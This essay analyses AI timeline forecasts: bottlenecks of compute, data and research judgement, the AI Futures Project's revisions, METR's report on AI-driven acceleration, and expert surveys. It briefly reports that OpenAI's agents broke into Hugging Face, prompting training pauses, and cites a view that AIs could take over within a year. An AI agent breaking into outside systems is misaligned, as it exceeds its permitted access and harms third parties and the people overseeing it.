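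Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If a company responds by buying far more computing power per employee, it is treating the two as substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

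Their second version counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even as a unit of computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

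The two versions lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, automated researchers might start a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, they could do so only if better software made each further percentage improvement easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

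Their data can't settle which version is right. They had 27 observations, one for each company and year, and their staff numbers didn't separate researchers from other employees. They also had no record of each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A few months later, Whitfill and colleagues assumed in one calculation that training used only a tenth of all research and development computing, which means experiments used nine times as much as training. The ratio's exact value wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows that it did. If it changed, the second estimate would be affected most, because it depends on the number of large experiments.

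How tight the bottleneck on experiments is depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size, they can do a thousand times as many. Human researchers already use small runs this way to some extent, so doing so doesn't by itself remove the bottleneck. AI researchers would loosen it if they became better than people at extrapolating. Davidson considers the shortage of experiments one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, but in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* he concludes there is a good chance it won't prevent one.

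AIs that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, experiments and training. This bottleneck seems to be easing. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. However, running more agents doesn't relieve the shortage of experiments and may make it worse.

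A forecaster who thinks σ is well below 1 should therefore base the date on growth in computing power, as in the table of dates above, and give software feedback little weight. One who thinks σ is above 1 can use the feedback model. The evidence doesn't rule out either view.

### Scarce data

Developers may also run out of text. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and projected that this would grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable total.

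The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives a reason to expect the shortage sooner. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters for each word, and such models seem to need more text for each parameter they use. The post estimates that a sparse model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, and much of that text was of poor quality.

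Developers can reuse text about five times with little loss, which stretches the archive to 1,200 trillion tokens. But if training computation grows fivefold a year and the need for data grows with its square root, developers will need more than twice as much data each year. The amount needed would rise from 400 trillion to 1,200 trillion tokens in less than a year and a half.

A shortage of training data slows AI progress less than it did when nearly all training consisted of predicting text, because computers can generate and check many of the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Data remains scarce for tasks that computers can't check. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's argument that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from their failures.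 Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. AI research partly avoids this delay because many of its experiments run inside a data centre.

### Weak research judgement

A computer can't easily score some parts of AI research, such as choosing experiments and recognising a dead end. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so that it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result.

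They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has drifted from what it usually receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to chips for experiments.

The authors rejected both AI-written papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they then gave up on good ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never found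 another, though it had 110 hours left.

The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, but the feedback didn't fix the drafts' problems. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

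A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced many of the same failures, so the first setup probably did not cause them. This agent found a better dataset, but it used up its budget in about two days.

This evidence is limited to two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on this work. Nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving well-defined scores.

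Newer models have not clearly removed the weakness. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The tasks differ from original AI research, but they are closer to it than most benchmarks are.

How much weak judgement slows research depends on how many tasks it leaves to people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the ceiling when AI labour is unlimited:

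greatest research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the human staff, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, capacity can rise at most fourfold. If AI can do 90%, the ceiling is a hundredfold. If σ is zero, those ceilings fall to twofold and tenfold. Weak judgement therefore limits capacity severely while AI can do only half the tasks, but the limit may become mild long before AI can do all of them.

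The shadow evaluations are good evidence against full automation of AI research in 2026, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion near 2040, because the problem would have to persist for years while developers replace their systems every few months.

### Slow adoption outside the laboratories

Slow adoption mainly delays transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies without hospitals or law firms changing how they work. But those companies need money for chips, and sales provide it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and growth like that supports its computing budget. If customers adopted AI more slowly, research would slow too.

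Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* discusses how long the gap between AGI and its widespread use might be. One argument for a short gap is that companies adopted computers slowly partly because they had to hire specialists to install and maintain them, whereas AGI could do that work itself and even plan the staff's training. The main argument for a long gap is regulation, which accounts for much of the post's probability of a gap longer than three years. Forecasters should add this gap when dating transformative AI but mostly leave it out when dating the intelligence explosion.

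### Pauses and pacing

Like regulation, some of the delays that AI companies accepted in 2026 were deliberate. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, which OpenAI said it would end only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

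Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the industry to coordinate its pace in order to gain an extra year or two.

A pause adds a fixed delay. If the whole field stops for two weeks, every later milestone moves by at most two weeks, whether it was due in 2030 or 2060. Some of the lost time may be recovered, because factories keep making chips while training stops. If only one company stops, the date may hardly move, since its competitors carry on. A delay of a year or two across the whole field would move a date of late 2033 to late 2034 or 2035, still well before 2040. A shortage of computing power, by contrast, slows progress for as long as it lasts, so it delays distant events the most.

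Forecasters should therefore say whether their date assumes no deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone expects superintelligence in 2033 if development continues freely and in 2040 if governments restrain it, and considers the two equally likely. The average is the middle of 2036, when this person doesn't expect superintelligence in either case. Giving both dates and a probability is much more useful, and it also lets readers tell, if 2033 passes without superintelligence, whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the politics.

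The probability of a deliberate slowdown also depends on the pace of progress. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a debate on whether to prepare for slowing down, during which many people became more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out. More capable AI can cause worse incidents, which make restrictions more likely. A forecaster who moves the technical date earlier should therefore consider assigning a higher probability to a deliberate delay.

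### The year in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most prominent recent use of the 2040 date depends entirely on a deliberate delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Axios' *First look* (2026) also described the proposal as coming from researchers who think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Kokotajlo repeated the point later that month in an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

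Whether governments could achieve a ten-year delay is a political question. One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, and thought that a government that believed this would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. The AI Futures Project claims only that its plan is plausible enough to aim for.

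The 2040 in the title shouldn't count as support for Cotra's 2040 or Moravec's, which were estimates of when the technology would be ready. In Plan A, the technology could have been ready in 2030, and the other ten years are the delay that Plan A recommends.

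## Combining the parts: how forecasters revised their dates in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, also forecasts when AI will reach each milestone if nobody deliberately delays it. Its forecasts are useful to study because it publishes its model, the values its authors put into it and many of their reasons for changing them. Between April 2025 and November 2026 its dates moved later, then earlier again, partly because of new evidence about AI and partly because of changes to the model.

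### How the model produces a date

The AI Futures model simulates the feedback loop between effective compute and AI research. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments, which speeds up further growth. The model runs the simulation many times with values drawn from each author's ranges, and the forecast is the distribution of dates at which the runs reach a milestone.

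The hardest value to set is the effective compute that an automated coder requires. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues set it in three ways:

- With time horizons, the forecaster chooses a horizon that would correspond to an automated coder. The model then works out how much effective compute AI needs to reach it.
- With uplift, the forecaster estimates how much AI speeds up coding now and how fast that speed-up is growing. The model infers when AI alone could do the full range of coding tasks.
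- With revenue, the forecaster guesses how much the leading AI company will be earning when it has an automated coder. The model links revenue to AI capability.

Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, and the index rises about 15 points a year. At that rate, an automated coder would be one year away if it corresponded to ten times today's revenue. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, which makes the wait 14 to 17 months. They recognize that revenue is a loose guide, because a company can also earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers or by raising its profit margin.

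They give uplift the most weight, because the uplift that marks an automated coder is less uncertain than the time horizon.

### A forecast from three numbers

A simpler version of the uplift method needs only three values. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were:

1. AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, an uplift of 2.
2. Uplift minus 1 doubles every five months.
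3. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means no help. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Doublings | Months | Automated coder |
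|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Threshold of 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

Making the threshold five times as high delays the date by only a year. The present uplift and its doubling time matter more, and neither is well known. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because it is the low end of the result from a METR trial that probably underestimated the benefit of AI. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in a survey.

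The surveys also suggest how fast uplift is growing. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in the first survey and 4 seven months later, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the second survey covered Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff biases the estimated trend only if they exaggerate more each time. However, the trend depends heavily on the first answer. If the first uplift had really been 1.5, the gain would have risen only sixfold, doubling every 2.7 months.

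Kokotajlo's full model gave a date about five months earlier than this calculation did. In that model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI's help with research speeds up the growth of effective compute.

The three authors used the same model with different values, then adjusted the results by judgement. These were their August forecasts for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
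|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland chose later dates than his model gave because he suspected it contained undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60%. Kokotajlo stayed close to his model. He was struck that his separate estimates from horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date.

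That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the values for all three methods, which also rely on the same forecast of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

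### Later dates in 2025

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion begins late that year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*. But Kokotajlo's median for the explosion moved to 2028 while the team was writing. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning about four in five plausible futures would be slower. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped forecast when AI would automate coding, also gave early dates less weight than the AI Futures team did.

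Kokotajlo's median dates show how the forecast has moved since then. They don't all refer to the same event.

| When he gave the forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
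| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

Kokotajlo first moved his date back mainly because he was convinced by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's reasoning about how much AI would still have to learn after it mastered the available benchmarks. He also said recent events, such as a slowdown in the gains from the main stage of training, had probably influenced his intuitions.

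The much larger delay of December 2025 came from a new model, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a significant reason was that the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the change to improvements in the model. The authors' personal forecasts moved less than the model did. Lifland had distrusted the old model and used 2030 instead of its date of December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder.

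The press treated the new dates as a retreat. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying a Guardian report, asked in the headline of *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. It quoted Kokotajlo as saying that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that his team's dates had been later than 2027 from the beginning. Most of the change in the model came from a different assumption about a speed-up that nobody had yet measured well, though readers who saw only the headlines would have thought that several years of disappointing progress had come to light.

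### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made many predictions that its authors could later check, which gave them another way to estimate a date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

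The scenario begins in April 2025, and AI automates coding 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, so AI would automate coding around December 2027. Superintelligence arrives in the scenario after 33 months, at the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029.

The result depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. In July they raised their estimate to about 75% as more data came in, and by August they put it between 70% and 90%. At 75%, full automation of coding moves to the summer of 2027.

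An overall pace can also hide slow progress on the prediction that matters most. Early in 2026, the authors estimated that the uplift from AI in software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that time. Part of the shortfall arose because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Revenue, by contrast, was at 80% of the predicted level and later overtook it. Critics pointed out that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres, which are less direct signs of an intelligence explosion.

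### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The project now estimated that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every seven months as METR had first found, so at least part of the revision reflected new measurements.

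The August dates were only slightly earlier, but several changes to the model partly cancelled out. Lifland and colleagues added the uplift and revenue methods. They also began to simulate the training run a developer needs before using a better algorithm, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. A third change corrected an error that had made the dates too early. The model had attributed all current progress to humans. As AI began to help, the model therefore underestimated how much effective compute had grown to produce the observed gains, and so how much it would take to reach the automated coder.

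The meaning of the forecast also changed in August, when the authors agreed to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for possible delays by governments, but some authors had assumed there would be none. The new definition would make the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for delays, even without any news about AI.

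New evidence also came from P-Zero Research, which was testing AI's research judgement. Its preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on tasks whose results a computer can check. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research judgement improves. Kirgis and colleagues had found poor judgement in AI agents, but the two findings are compatible because their agents had to choose a direction over several days with no score to guide them. The forecast depends heavily on which kind of judgement a company needs to replace its researchers.

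### The November 2026 post

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues published the post whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". It gives these probabilities, on the condition that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down:

| Milestone | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029. Lifland: median around 2030 | All the authors: likely during 2027 |
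| Top-expert-dominating AI | Kokotajlo: later than the superhuman AI researcher | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |

Because a superhuman AI researcher fully automates coding, the first row also implies that an automated coder is likely by the end of 2027. The post doesn't claim that superintelligence is more likely than not in that year.

The main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The model underestimated the speed-up before full automation, which the forecasters had reduced in December 2025. That reduction was the main reason their dates moved later, and if METR is right, it was a mistake.

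Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's measurements of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
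| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Use only the AI Futures simulations that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives a date in 2027 even if AI never accelerates research more than it does already. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements can sustain an explosion without more chips. In that case it gives superintelligence in about a year, and a superhuman AI researcher has to come before that.

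The last method keeps the August model and its ranges unchanged. Lifland and colleagues discard every simulation that doesn't show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 and take the median date from the rest. In most of the remaining simulations, AI has unusually good research judgement by September 2026, and in the middle case it already matches a median human researcher. When they also require a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the dates move later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the rise in most of the simulations they had kept.

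### How much depends on one report

The filtered model treats the 1.7-fold figure as exact, which gives METR's very uncertain estimates too much weight. Suppose a forecaster initially gave a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7-fold, and now thinks METR's findings would be ten times as likely if this were true as if it were false. The probability should rise to 29%, or to 68% if the findings were fifty times as likely, but filtering raises it to 100%.

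The forecaster may reasonably decide that 4% was far too low to begin with, but that is also a reason to distrust the model that produced it, including the few simulations that pass the filter. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the model's parameter values and structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions.

They respond to the charge of relying on one report by saying that METR's was the largest of many influences. Two of the methods don't need it. Extending the staff's reported uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own measurements of automation gives late 2027. Both dates are well before Lifland's August median of around 2030, so there is some reason to expect an earlier date even without METR's report. But both methods use data from Anthropic, and the authors acknowledge that staff may overestimate their uplift. The evidence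 for a large revision therefore extends beyond one report but still comes mostly from one company.

The change in uplift is also surprisingly abrupt. Early in 2026, uplift was the measure furthest behind the scenario, but by November the authors considered AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may really have grown that fast. The earlier estimate may also have been too low, or METR's too high, and in either of those cases the apparent growth is a poor guide to future growth. Extrapolating from the two estimates is risky because they were made by different methods and each has a wide margin of error.

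In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks. He thinks some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments, which METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule out.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. People who expect late dates often argue that AI will need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about this. The objection matters a lot for the probability of the second milestone, top-expert-dominating AI. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance to top-expert-dominating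 AI by the end of that year, this implies a 71% chance that the second follows the first within the year. If that chance is halved, the probability of the second milestone falls to 25%, even though the first stays at 70%.

METR also gives a reason for caution about the first step. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model.

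### The shape of the curve

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. A central complaint was that the dates depended more on the choice of curve than on data. In 45% of cases the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last, and it separately assumed that AI's help would speed up research.

Suppose AI has a time horizon of one hour, the target is 2,000 hours, and the first doubling takes five months. If every doubling takes five months, AI reaches the target in 55 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches it in 34 months. In the second case, the time horizon also becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start. Starting from one minute instead of one hour would delay the target date by about 30 months in the first case but only seven in the second,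 so the second forecast hardly depends on what AI can do now.

nostalgebraist drew the conclusion that people who doubted an imminent intelligence explosion before seeing the model had no reason to change their minds afterwards. This is fair if the curve does most of the work. A model can still make its authors' assumptions clear enough for others to find the one they reject, as titotal did.

The AI 2027 forecasters replied that they had explained their reasons for expecting faster growth. Horizons had been doubling about every four months in 2024 and 2025, and they expected AI to speed up research before it could fully automate coding. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland also argued that people can't avoid relying on some forecast, because those who refuse to estimate a date still have to make choices that depend on it, and so act on an unstated guess.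 For example, a student deciding whether to go to law school would pay a high cost up front and recover it over a career, so the decision depends on when AGI will arrive.

That reply justifies making a forecast, but not choosing a particular curve. The uplift method of 2026 is a better answer to titotal because it extrapolates over a shorter distance. With Kokotajlo's August values, an automated coder is 4.2 doublings away. That takes 21 months if every doubling takes the same time, or 18 if each takes 10% less time than the one before. The choice of curve therefore matters less than the estimate of the present uplift, which researchers can try to measure.

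### Dates that move both ways

Kokotajlo's dates moved more than a year later during 2025, then earlier by a similar amount during 2026. Critics can reasonably ask why anyone should trust the latest date when the previous ones lasted only a few months.

A careful forecaster's dates should move earlier about as often as they move later, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. The size of the revisions is more informative than their direction. Kokotajlo's August range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and his median dates for that milestone since December 2025 all fall inside it. His revisions are consistent with the uncertainty he stated, which anyone who quoted only his median would have missed.

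The reasons for the revisions are a bigger concern. The December 2025 delay came mostly from an assumption that the forecasters' main evidence contradicted eleven months later. Forecasters who publish a new date could run the new data through the old model to show readers how much of the revision came from evidence, and the old data through the new model to show how much came from modelling. The AI Futures Project did something like the first test in November, when it filtered its existing model, but the effects of evidence and modelling are harder to separate in its earlier revisions.

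### Other forecasters in 2026

METR's report led several other people to revise their expectations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks very rapid progress is likely very soon, and that AIs could potentially take over within six to twelve months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The six to twelve months don't belong in an average with the dates above because they refer to how soon a takeover could happen, not to a median date for an intelligence explosion.

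Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given early dates before METR's report. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This milestone is close to the superhuman AI researcher but may be harder to reach, because a company could prefer AI researchers to human ones and still have people approve each training run. Clark has information that outsiders lack, and a financial interest in how people see Anthropic's progress.

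Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project moved its forecast in the right direction but somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were progressing. On this view, a forecaster who moved by three years in November had given those statements too little weight.

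His difference with Lifland and colleagues is smaller than it appears from their headline. One forecaster could give the milestone a 45% chance in 2027 and another 55%, and only the second would call it likely. Mowshowitz points out that past measurements are noisy and small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. He therefore recommends plans that would work if superintelligence came in 2027, with a fallback if it took longer.

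## Checking the date against surveys and past forecasts

The people who revised their dates after METR's report follow AI closely, but they are a small group and they read each other's work. Surveys cover many more researchers, so they are a useful check on a date worked out from distance and pace. If a forecaster's date differs from a survey's by ten years, the forecaster may have made a mistake, or the survey question may have been about a different event. To find out, the forecaster needs to know who answered the survey, when they answered and what the question was.

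### The main surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the survey behind many early dates between 2040 and 2050. In 2012 and 2013 they asked by what year there would be an even chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median answer was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The fourth, people from a conference on AGI, had a median of 2040 and sent 72 of the 170 replies. The overall median therefore depends heavily on how many of them replied.

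Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues about a more demanding milestone, "high-level machine intelligence". The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They consider only whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them, and assume that science continues without serious disruption.

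In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies, which gave a 50% chance by 2042.

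The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel instead. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, included 205 AI experts and 52 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

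| Survey | When asked | Replies | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 (21%) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 (17%) | Same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | Same | 2042 |
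| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 205 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 52 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |

(The 2023 survey's published paper moves the 2022 date to 2060, which is why some comparisons give a 13-year shift and others 12.)

Open forecasting sites give earlier dates. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, about 1,900 people had answered a question on the "first general AI system" by August 2026. Their median was 2033, according to Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*. The system must pass several tests, including assembling a complicated model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. A second question, on a "weakly general" system, has easier tests and no robotics, and its median was 2028. In January 2026, Samotsvety,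 a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave dates much closer to those in the surveys. Its eight forecasters put the chance of AGI at 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164.

### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts' own survey contains the largest known effect of question wording. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants estimate when machines will be able to do every task, while others estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2023 the date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. In December 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years.

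These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what is feasible. AI Impacts also assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they answer the question about occupations. That may make them think of obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind.

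Sarma and colleagues find that a question's framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year. The second framing tends to produce later dates, so AI Impacts asks some people the first question and others the second.

An intelligence explosion may need AI to take over only one occupation, AI research, so survey dates for all tasks or all occupations don't quite measure when it would begin. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2035 doesn't contradict a survey that gives 2042 for every task, including plumbing and surgery. They would contradict it if they also expected superintelligence a year later, since superintelligence would probably master the remaining tasks soon afterwards.

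### Conditions and old answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel's median forecast puts at 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of only 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. Dilmegani gives the experts' conditional dates as 2039 for 25% and 2065 for 75%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because medians from many people don't combine exactly, but quoting 2050 without its condition makes the experts' forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

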